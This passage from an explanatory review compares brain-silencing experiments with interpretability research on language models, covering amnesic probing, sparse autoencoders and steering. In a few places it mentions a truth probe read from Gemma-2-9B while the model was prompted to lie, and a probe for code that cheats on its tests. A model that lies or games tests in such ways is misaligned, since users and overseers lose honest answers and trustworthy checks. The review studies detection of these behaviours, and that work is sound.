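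For a one-word answer, sampling resembles noise added after the readout. It can create a gap between a probe and the model's sampled answers, but the gap disappears if the researcher takes the most probable token or a majority vote over many samples. Sampling cannot explain the results in which models gave wrong answers without it.

Sampling has a larger effect when a model reasons in writing, because each sampled token becomes input for every later one. Suppose a model solving an arithmetic problem writes 52 instead of 42. If it relies on that number afterward, its later hidden states will be much the same as for a different problem in which 52 is the correct intermediate result. The error then behaves like information-limiting noise, because all the later states share it and reading more of them will not reveal it. Unlike noise from the eye, though, this error leaves the original question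 available, and a model that attends to the earlier text can still correct it.

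## Encoded but unused information in the brain

Noise and readout weights limit a choice only if the recorded neurons contribute to it. But neurons can carry information about a stimulus, or even about the animal's decision, without influencing the choice.

Neural activity can encode information without driving the behavior being studied for several reasons. The activity may serve another purpose, such as guiding attention or adjusting the animal's posture. It may be a copy of a decision that another part of the brain has made, known as corollary discharge when the decision is a command to move. Later brain areas may also be unable to extract the information. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) discusses information in the timing of spikes. If a neuron fires sooner after one stimulus than after another, a researcher who knows when the stimulus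 appeared can identify it from the delay, but a brain area with no independent record of that moment cannot.

A decoder can succeed in all of these cases. The most direct way to find out whether the animal uses the activity is to remove or silence neurons (ablation) and see whether behavior changes.

### Silencing area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the monkey's parietal cortex, becomes active when the animal plans an eye movement. While a monkey judges the direction of a moving pattern, the firing rates of many LIP neurons ramp up or down, and they ramp faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of the evidence, so in one influential model LIP adds up the motion signals from area MT, or at least reflects the total.

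*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested both areas in the same two monkeys. The monkeys watched a cluster of small striped patches for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report which way most of the motion went. The researchers recorded from each area and later silenced part of it with muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing. They measured sensitivity as the slope of the curve relating the monkey's choices to motion strength.

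| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP neurons predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT neurons, but only silencing MT clearly impaired those choices. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern outside the part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons covered, so drowsiness or lost interest could not explain the impairment.

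Electrodes confirmed that the drug had also stopped neurons in LIP from firing, and it changed the monkeys' behavior in a different task. When they could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often, and their eye movements toward that side were less accurate. LIP therefore seems to help select where to look. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, concluded that its role in free choices depends largely on which part of the body makes the response.

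The timing of the measurements may help explain why LIP predicted choices so well. Katz and colleagues counted MT spikes while the pattern was moving. They counted LIP spikes in a 400-millisecond window that ended just before the eye movement, by which time the motion had often stopped. At that point, a neuron preparing the eye movement would predict the choice regardless of how the monkey had made it.

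#### Replies

The silenced LIP neurons covered a part of the visual field that contained one of the two targets but never the moving pattern. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that LIP might matter more when the pattern is in that area, as it was in earlier recordings of monkeys sorting stimuli into categories.

David Freedman's laboratory has since used silencing in its work on categorization. University of Chicago's *Study examines role of posterior parietal cortex in recognizing and categorizing images* reports that the posterior parietal cortex, which includes LIP, plays a crucial role in decisions about images in view. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* summarizes earlier experiments by the laboratory in which monkeys sorted moving dots into arbitrary categories and responded with their hands. According to that summary, silencing LIP showed that it has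 a causal role in evaluating the stimulus. This is compatible with Katz and colleagues' result if LIP helps a monkey judge what it sees but is not needed to turn a judgment of motion into an eye movement.

A second reply is that monkeys learn to manage without LIP. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four became less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on only about 60% of trials when that target was correct, compared with 80% to 100% when the other target was correct.

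The bias faded almost completely within 500 trials. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. The neurons stayed silent throughout, so other parts of the brain must have compensated.

The typical session in the earlier experiment had 409 trials, so averaging over the whole session could have diluted a brief bias. But Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left many relevant neurons active, so the monkeys could adjust almost at once. They also suggest that the conspicuous striped patches gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

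Even so, the deficit was narrower than LIP's activity would suggest. Silencing LIP shifted the monkeys' decision cutoff but did not consistently affect their sensitivity. One possible reason is that the researchers silenced LIP in only one hemisphere, and LIP in the other also carries evidence for both answers. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* found that silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, made monkeys gather more evidence before they answered, which silencing LIP had not done.

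The parietal area VIP shows a similar mismatch. Its activity correlates strongly with monkeys' choices when they judge their heading, but they judge it about as well without VIP. Some neurons in and around LIP also respond to the number of items in a display, but *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports that silencing this region did not show it to be uniquely important for judging number.

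If silencing a brain area doesn't impair performance on a task, this shows at most that the animal can do the task without that area. The area may still contribute when it is intact. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that an impairment can also be misleading, because silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on it.

### Movement signals across mouse cortex

In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) compared decoding with silencing across the whole upper surface of the mouse's cortex. Striped patterns appeared on screens to the mouse's left and right, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring the one with higher contrast to the center. If no pattern appeared, it had to hold the wheel still, so the task separated the decision to move from the choice of direction.

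The researchers tested what they could decode from each place in the cortex while holding everything else constant. They could decode the presence of a pattern only from the visual cortex and the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. By 25 milliseconds before the wheel turned, they could decode from most of the cortex whether the mouse was about to move. They could not decode the direction of the turn from any imaged region, and with electrodes they found only a few neurons that predicted it.

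The team then used a laser to silence 52 sites, choosing a site at random from trial to trial. The table combines these results with the electrode recordings:

| Area | Neurons encoding the pattern | Neurons predicting movement | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | Choices shifted by 35 points |
| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | Choices shifted by 22 points |
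| Primary motor cortex | Few or none | 15.3% | No change in choices; wheel turned about 21% more slowly |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | Few or none | 20.1% | No change in choices |

(The neuron counts for the visual cortex come from its primary area only. The laser light spread too far to silence that area alone.)

Silencing the visual or secondary motor cortex made the mice behave as though the pattern on the opposite side were missing. Across sites, the size of this bias closely followed how accurately the researchers could decode the pattern there. But how well a site predicted movement was unrelated to whether silencing it stopped the mouse from moving. The mice could still decide to move when the areas with the strongest movement signals were silenced, even at higher laser power.

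Timing supports the same conclusion. Brief laser pulses impaired choices if they reached the visual cortex up to 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, or the secondary motor cortex between 52 and 174 milliseconds after. Each period ended at about the time information about the pattern peaked in that area.

#### Predicting the effect of silencing

To link activity to choices more exactly, Zatka-Haas and colleagues fitted a model in which an unknown circuit adds up the signals from both areas. The evidence for a left turn is

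Z_left = a + v₁V_right + v₂V_left + m₁M_right + m₂M_left

where V and M are activity in the visual and secondary motor cortex of each hemisphere, and a is a constant. The right hemisphere comes first because it processes the left side of the visual field. A similar sum gives Z_right, and the probabilities follow from

P(left) / P(no turn) = exp(Z_left)

and the matching equation for right turns.

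The weights were fitted without any silencing data. The weight v₂ was negative, so activity in the left visual cortex counted against a left turn. The weight m₂ was positive, so activity in the secondary motor cortex on either side of the brain encouraged turns in both directions, especially toward the opposite side.

Setting an area's activity to zero in the model gives a prediction of what silencing that area would do. When a pattern appears on the left, silencing the right visual cortex removes evidence for a left turn and the signal that holds back a right turn, so the model predicted more turns in the wrong direction. It also predicted that silencing the secondary motor cortex would make the mouse miss more patterns without increasing wrong turns. A further experiment gave results close to both predictions. This is much stronger evidence that the mice use the activity than a decoder's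 accuracy would be, because the model predicted what happened when the activity was missing.

The movement signals may instead control fine details of the paw's movement, which would fit the slower wheel turns, or accompany fidgeting and changes of posture. They may also be corollary discharge from the circuits that start the movement. Zatka-Haas and colleagues could not rule out that several cortical regions jointly contribute to the decision to move, so that silencing one small site makes no difference. Testing that would require silencing several regions at once.

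### Intersection information

Silencing every candidate signal is impractical, so researchers also look for evidence of use in ordinary recordings. If an animal relies on a signal, it should make more mistakes on trials when the signal indicates the wrong stimulus. Panzeri and colleagues use the term "intersection information" for the part of the stimulus information that also informs the animal's choice on the same trial. Their simplest measure is the share of trials on which a decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also chooses correctly.

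Suppose an animal is right on 75 of 100 trials and a decoder can identify the stimulus on 80 of them from either of two features of the neural activity:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder right, animal right | 60 | 72 |
| Decoder right, animal wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Decoder wrong, animal right | 15 | 3 |
| Decoder wrong, animal wrong | 5 | 17 |
| **Intersection information** | **0.60** | **0.72** |
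| **Expected by chance** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

If the decoder and the animal were right independently of each other, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of trials. Feature A does not exceed this chance level, because the animal is right 75% of the time whether or not the decoder reads the stimulus correctly from feature A. The feature therefore predicts the stimulus but gives no further information about the choice. With feature B, the animal is right on 90% of trials when the decoder is right and only 15% when the decoder is wrong. The two features have the same decoding accuracy, so that measure alone cannot distinguish them.

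Feature A agrees with the animal's choice on 65 of the 100 trials, which is better than chance, because both tend to follow the stimulus. Researchers must therefore hold the stimulus fixed before they treat a correlation between activity and choice as evidence that the animal uses the activity.

#### Signals that predict both stimulus and choice

The activity of a set of neurons can predict both the stimulus and the choice without helping the animal choose correctly. Panzeri and colleagues imagine two neurons that both fire early after a green light and late after a blue one. If r₁ and r₂ are the times of their first spikes, the sum r₁ + r₂ indicates the color. A later area without information about when the light appeared can only compare the two spike times, so it uses their difference, r₁ − r₂, which affects the choice but is unrelated to the color.

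If an animal tells colors apart using something other than spike times, such as the number of spikes, its accuracy will still rise as the colors become easier to distinguish, and so will the accuracy of a decoder that uses spike times. Similar curves for neurons and behavior, like those the classic MT experiments compared, are therefore not enough to show that the animal uses those neurons; the decoder and the animal must also make errors on the same trials.

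#### Measurements in rats and mice

A measure based on decoding accuracy depends on the choice of decoder. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, proposed one that does not:

I_II(S; R; C) = min[SI(C: S, R), SI(S: R, C)]

Here S is the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. The first term is the information about the choice that could be obtained from either the stimulus or the response alone. The second is the information about the stimulus that could be obtained from either the response or the choice alone. The first term is not enough by itself because, under this definition, the stimulus and response can share information about the choice even when they are unrelated to each other. Taking the smaller of the two terms gives zero whenever the response carries no information about the stimulus. The result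 cannot exceed the information that any two of the three variables carry about each other.

Pica and colleagues measured intersection information in 299 neurons from the somatosensory cortex of rats that used their whiskers to tell textures apart. Spike timing and firing rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture. But intersection information made up about 80% of the texture information in spike timing and only 30% of that in firing rate, which suggests that the rats made better use of timing.

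They also found that, in mice reporting where a sound came from, intersection information was 24% of the stimulus information in the auditory cortex and 73% in the posterior parietal cortex. These percentages have wide margins of error (11 and 24 percentage points) and exaggerate the difference between the areas. In absolute terms, the average neuron carried 0.0023 bits of intersection information in the auditory cortex and 0.0036 in the parietal cortex. The auditory percentage is lower partly because auditory neurons seemed to carry more information about the sound, although that difference was not statistically significant.

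### Object categories in the human brain

Researchers can rarely silence areas of the human brain, so they have tried to connect decoding with behavior in other ways. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) used reaction times. For each small cluster of voxels (the blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures), they fitted a linear decoder to separate categories of pictures, such as animate and inanimate things. If the brain draws a similar boundary, pictures far from it should be easier to categorize, so people should respond to them faster.

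The researchers scanned 15 people in each of two experiments and collected reaction times from other people online. They then counted the voxels where they could decode the category and those where distance from the boundary predicted reaction time:

| Categories | Decodable | Predicts reaction time, first category | Predicts reaction time, second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, experiment 1 | 11,745 | 6,410 | 0 |
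| Animate or inanimate, experiment 2 | 8,824 | 2,015 | 0 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 | 0 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers could decode whether a picture showed something animate throughout the ventral visual stream, the pathway most closely associated with recognizing objects. The link to reaction time covered a larger share of the later areas than of the earlier ones. In the second experiment, they could also decode the category from the prefrontal cortex, but they found no sign that the information there was in a form suited to the categorization task.

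Despite the smaller counts for reaction time, the remaining information may still be useful. The people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task, and the information might matter for something other than sorting pictures. The second experiment also had only 27 animate pictures, which makes a correlation with reaction time hard to detect. The zeros for inanimate things may arise because people look for evidence of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they don't find any. The strength of the evidence for "inanimate" would then not affect their speed.

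A link between decodability and reaction time doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either, because large or colorful objects might be both easier to decode and quicker to recognize. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore claim only that the information is in a form the brain could use.

Studying errors comes closer to testing for intersection information. *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (MRC CBU, 2021) describes a study in which activity in certain frontal and parietal regions predicted which kind of error a person would make, but activity elsewhere in the brain did not.

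### Why intervention is still needed

Intersection information cannot distinguish a signal that drives the choice from a copy of one that does. If area 2 drives the choice and area 1 receives a faithful copy of its signal, both signals will be wrong on the same trials and will predict the animal's mistakes. LIP would probably have scored well on this measure, since its activity followed both the motion and the choice. To separate the two cases, researchers must change activity in area 1 without changing area 2 and see whether the choice changes.

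Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, did something similar with two signals from the same place. They recorded local field potentials (slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells) in area MT or V4 of four monkeys. Muscimol stopped the local neurons from firing and made the monkeys less accurate. The field potentials weakened but did not disappear, because they also reflect input from elsewhere.

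Before the injection, fluctuations in two frequency bands predicted the monkeys' choices slightly better than chance. When the neurons stopped firing, choice probability in the band from 70 to 150 cycles per second fell from 0.521 to 0.501, as expected if that band reflected signals the area contributes to the decision. In the band from 30 to 70 cycles per second, it hardly changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. Neurons that are not firing cannot influence a choice, so the second signal must have come from somewhere else. Without the injection, the two bands would have looked almost equally relevant to the decision.

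Decoding of the stimulus from the higher band did not change significantly either. In V4, accuracy was 62.6% before the injection and 61.6% after, so information about the stimulus apparently still reached an area that could no longer pass it on. The MT result is less informative because accuracy there was only 56.6% before the injection and fell to 51.9%, close to chance.

Silencing a whole brain area doesn't reveal which of its signals the animal uses. Mice rely on their visual cortex to compare contrasts, and monkeys rely on MT to judge motion, but they may not use all the information in those areas. For example, mice may not use the fine orientation signal that Stringer and colleagues decoded from visual cortex, even though they need that area for many visual tasks. Testing this would require changing that signal without changing the rest of the area's activity.

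In a touch experiment described by Panzeri and colleagues, mice used their whiskers to locate a pole. Both the rate and the timing of spikes in the somatosensory cortex predicted the pole's position and the mouse's choice. The researchers then used light to make the neurons fire when no pole was within reach. Changing the firing rate was enough to make the mice respond as if they had touched a pole, and adding realistic timing made no further difference. In the task where rats identified textures, timing seemed to matter more than rate, but no one had tested this by intervention. The tasks also differ, so rats may need timing to identify a texture even if mice do not need it to locate a pole.

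An artificial pattern of neural activity strong enough to change behavior may almost never occur naturally, in which case the experiment will overstate its importance. Activating every neuron at once with light will also fail to reveal a code that depends on differences in timing between neighboring cells. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend using recordings to identify which patterns normally occur and carry information, then imposing those patterns to see whether the animal's choices change accordingly.

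## Encoded but unused information in networks

Researchers can remove one signal from a neural network's hidden state and leave the rest intact, which they can rarely do in a brain area. They subtract what a probe decodes, run the remaining layers as usual, and check whether the network's answer changes.

### Removing a direction

Suppose a probe has the weight vector w, scaled to a length of 1. The part of the hidden state h that the probe reads is (w·h)w, and subtracting it gives

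h′ = h − (w·h)w

This step is a projection. Afterward w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer tell any two inputs apart. At the final layer, the effect on the output follows directly. The projection changes the logit margin, u·h, by

−(w·h)(u·w)

If u and w are perpendicular, the margin doesn't change, however accurate the probe is. This formula doesn't apply to earlier layers because the layers that follow them are nonlinear, so researchers have to run the network to see how the margin changes.

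Even when answers do change, the cause may be a shift in the average margin rather than lost information. Suppose w·h averages 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, and u·w is 0.5. Removing the direction lowers the average margin by 3 for true statements and by 2 for false ones. The two averages move 1 closer together, which is a real loss of information about truth. But the margins also fall by 2.5 on average, which has the same effect as raising the decision cutoff and could turn many answers from True to False. Setting w·h to 5 for every statement would remove the same information without shifting the average margin.

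### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words, relies on the grammatical properties that probes find in it. The researchers used projections to remove a property from BERT's last layer, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Removing one direction is rarely enough to erase a property, because a new probe can usually find it in the remaining directions. The researchers therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They fitted a linear classifier, projected out its directions, fitted another classifier to what was left, and repeated this until the latest one did little better than always guessing the most common label. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, removed 264 directions from a 768-dimensional hidden state.

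Removing that many directions could harm predictions regardless of what they encoded, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. As a second control, they supplied the correct label for the removed property and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94% of the time before any removal:

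| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
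| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well above chance, but removing the boundary information did not hurt performance. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much performance fell. This comparison is rough because the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. Removing 738 directions leaves little of the hidden state, and removing that many at random did nearly as much harm.

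The researchers repeated the test with the word hidden, as it is during BERT's training. Removing information about broad parts of speech cut accuracy from 57% to 33%. Most of the loss fell on words with a mainly grammatical role. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, BERT predicted "rotate" where the hidden word was "and".

Removing phrase boundaries from the last layer again had little effect, but removing them from some middle layers lowered accuracy. BERT may use the boundaries in those middle layers and merely retain them afterward. Whether a network uses a property can therefore depend on the layer.

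#### A gentler removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment and found that INLP removes much more than its target. In this version, removing random directions did more damage than removing grammatical relations or detailed parts of speech, so by the test's own logic, INLP gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

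They compared INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average hidden state of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all the information about the property that a linear probe could use, and it changes the hidden state less than INLP does. For grammatical relations, these two methods each removed 41 directions, and INLP removed 779.

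| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

(The figures are word prediction accuracies, from a starting point of 94.1%.)

Removing the same small number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%, so BERT seems to use all three properties. But removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, compared with more than 85 in the original test. Most of that larger drop probably came from other information that INLP also removed.

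### Properties that training does not require

A network can also encode a property that did not help it in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. A second set of the same size contained the usual mix of tenses.

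The researchers then probed both networks for tense. In one design, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the one trained on the mixture. Accuracy was also similar across the two networks when the researchers probed for whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%).

Much of this information came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings instead of ones already trained on other text, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy again depended little on whether the training data varied in tense.

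To rule out any help from natural language, the researchers used an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted an irrelevant letter, *c*, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which performed the main task equally well. A network with spare capacity may keep irrelevant information because nothing in training removes it.

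These networks were much smaller than modern language models and had older designs. Language models also differ in that almost any property of a text helps to predict some word somewhere, so most of what a probe finds in them was probably useful in training. That information may still play no part in the answer to a particular question.

A property's importance can also change during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) examined two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 stages of training. At each stage, they measured what share of the sensitivity of the model's prediction error lay in the directions that encoded a concept. For parts of speech, this share peaked early and then declined, though probes could still decode them well. Decodability and influence on predictions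 can therefore change differently during training, although the smaller share doesn't mean that the model had stopped using parts of speech.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Removing a whole property does not show which parts of a probe's signal matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided a truth probe into smaller pieces and tested them separately. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and prompted it to answer True or False, but incorrectly.

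The probe was a single direction in layer 20, found with a method from earlier research on truth in language models. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, even though the model had been told to lie.

#### Sparse autoencoders

To divide the probe's signal, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of parts:

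h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each part, or feature, has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ that varies with the input. This autoencoder had 16,384 features. Training encourages most activations to be zero on any one input, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a recognizable concept. The probe's score then also splits into parts:

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's margin between True and False, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature's activation would change the margin.

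Most of the probe's top features were not among those to which the output was most sensitive. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. The probe and the output are still related, since chance alone would produce an overlap of less than 1 feature in the top 100.

#### Ablating the features

The researchers then ablated sets of features by subtracting their contributions, fᵢdᵢ, from the hidden state. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still gave a valid True or False answer every time. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

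The difference between 27% and 6% is at the high end of the results. Over five resamplings of the data, removing 23 shared features flipped an average of 10.5% of answers, and removing 23 probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The shared features still had a larger effect on new statements, but it was less than one and a half times that of the probe-only features. As the researchers removed more shared features, the effect peaked at 31% with 96 features and then fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the margin in the opposite direction.

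In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. Because the prompt asked for wrong answers, the model was following it slightly more often after the removal.

Before the ablation, the model answered True to 710 of the 800 statements, so most flips were bound to go toward False. But the flip rate was also higher for True answers (12%) than for False ones (4%). Tiwari and colleagues attribute this difference to the removal of evidence for True. It could also be a change of cutoff like the one in the earlier example, because subtracting features that are active on many statements can lower all the margins together. The flips show that the features influence the output, but not that the model uses them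 to distinguish true statements from false ones. Comparing the margin's AUC before and after the ablation would help settle that.

#### Why the rankings mislead

A feature can align closely with a probe and still contribute little to its score, because the contribution is the feature's alignment multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a typical activation of 2 adds 0.6. Ranking by alignment alone would put the first feature above the second, even though it contributes less.

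Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features that together reproduced the probe's actual scores. Removing 16 of these flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features and 6.1% for the 16 features most aligned with the probe. The selection used no information about the model's output, so the probe was a better guide to influence than the comparison between shared and probe-only features suggests, as long as the researchers took activation into account.

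Ranking features by gradient was not reliable either. Ablating the 16 features ranked highest by gradient flipped only 5.4% of answers. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas ablation removes a feature completely, and removing a rarely active feature changes little.

Removing the truth probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does not entirely ignore this information. A small number of features account for much of the direction's influence on the answers.

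#### A sharper separation

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a cleaner split between the features a probe uses and those that drive the model's output. They traced which features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word. Removing features that contributed only to a toxicity probe's score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the next words. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and barely affected the probe's score.

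Neuropsychologists use the same logic, called double dissociation, when damage to one brain area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different area does the reverse. The researchers, however, chose each set of features because it affected one outcome and not the other, so some separation was expected. The next word was also often unrelated to any judgment about toxicity. For example, after a sentence reporting that a platform had received an abusive message, the model might continue with "removed". The toxicity features could matter a good deal if the model had to decide whether to repeat the message.

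The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features that fed only the truth probe lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed 25% of the next words.

### Good decoding and weak control

Instead of removing information, researchers can replace it and check whether the answer changes to match. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, did this with hierarchies, such as Tokyo belonging to Japan, which belongs to Eastern Asia. They fitted a direction v for each category and measured how often these directions identified the right category for a new item. They then tried to move the item into another category by changing its hidden state at every layer:

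h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

Here β sets the strength of the change. An intervention succeeded if the new category became more probable than the old one. The results for two of the four models were:

| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, decoding | 76% | 69% | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, intervention | 63% | 14% | 69% | 75% | 65% |
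| Qwen3-14B, decoding | 76% | 58% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B, intervention | 55% | 12% | 25% | 46% | 12% |

In Qwen3-14B, the directions identified the right category for 80% of organisms but could change the answer for only 12%. Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the models could already classify correctly in a multiple-choice test, so Qwen must have had usable information about these categories, and the low figure doesn't show that this information went unused. More likely, the fitted directions captured something that accompanies the information but has little effect on the output. The information that determines the answer may lie in other directions or in a form that adding a vector cannot change.

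In Llama 3.1 8B, directions fitted on one subject often identified categories in another, but intervening along them was much less effective at changing answers there. Some cues that help a decoder seem to be common to many subjects, while those that affect answers seem more specific.

Where the interventions worked, their effects were fairly specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted directions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. The researchers also changed the model's representation of Tiberias to place the city in Morocco instead of Israel. When asked about larger regions, the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. Just making the word "Morocco" more likely would not obviously have changed these rankings. But the test of success was lenient, because the new category only had to outrank the old one. It ranked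 first among all the choices in just 31% of cases.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures of an intervention's quality. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes anything else. They tested both on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys".

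The researchers fitted separate probes, on data not used for the intervention, to check what each method had done. After a perfect removal, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural should give each answer a probability of 50%. A probe for the number of the other noun should give the same output as before. The table shows three methods at the settings that gave the best balance:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
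|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep (switches singular and plural) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM (switches them using a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

#### Incomplete removal

A nonlinear probe still detected much of the property after INLP, which removes only what a linear classifier can find. Later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use what remains. If the answers don't change after an incomplete removal, the property may still be responsible for them.

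A sparse autoencoder can also fail to capture the signal that a probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues also examined a Qwen3-8B probe for code that cheats on its tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original hidden states. Because the features lacked most of the signal, these results don't support any conclusion about the model's behavior.

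#### Damage to other information

FGSM changed the target more thoroughly than INLP but also disturbed the other noun much more. Canby and colleagues found this tradeoff in every method they tested, and no method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method that balanced the two measures better than three earlier methods on most of its grammatical tests, including tests of Llama 3 8B.

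Selectivity scores also cover only the properties a researcher thinks to check. In the BERT experiment, researchers checked only one other noun. The comparison between INLP and gentler methods suggests how much unmeasured damage removing information can do.

#### Backup pathways

A property completely removed at one layer may reappear in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes of later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers had largely restored the property, either from nonlinear traces or from the rest of the input. Removing it from layers in the second half of BERT reduced probe accuracy in later layers by 17 to 46 points.

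*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a similar problem with the direction that separates one language from another. Adding this direction to the hidden states reliably changed which language the models wrote in. Removing it sometimes had a strong effect too, but never completely erased the information about language, so this direction is not the only place where the models encode it.

#### Unnatural values

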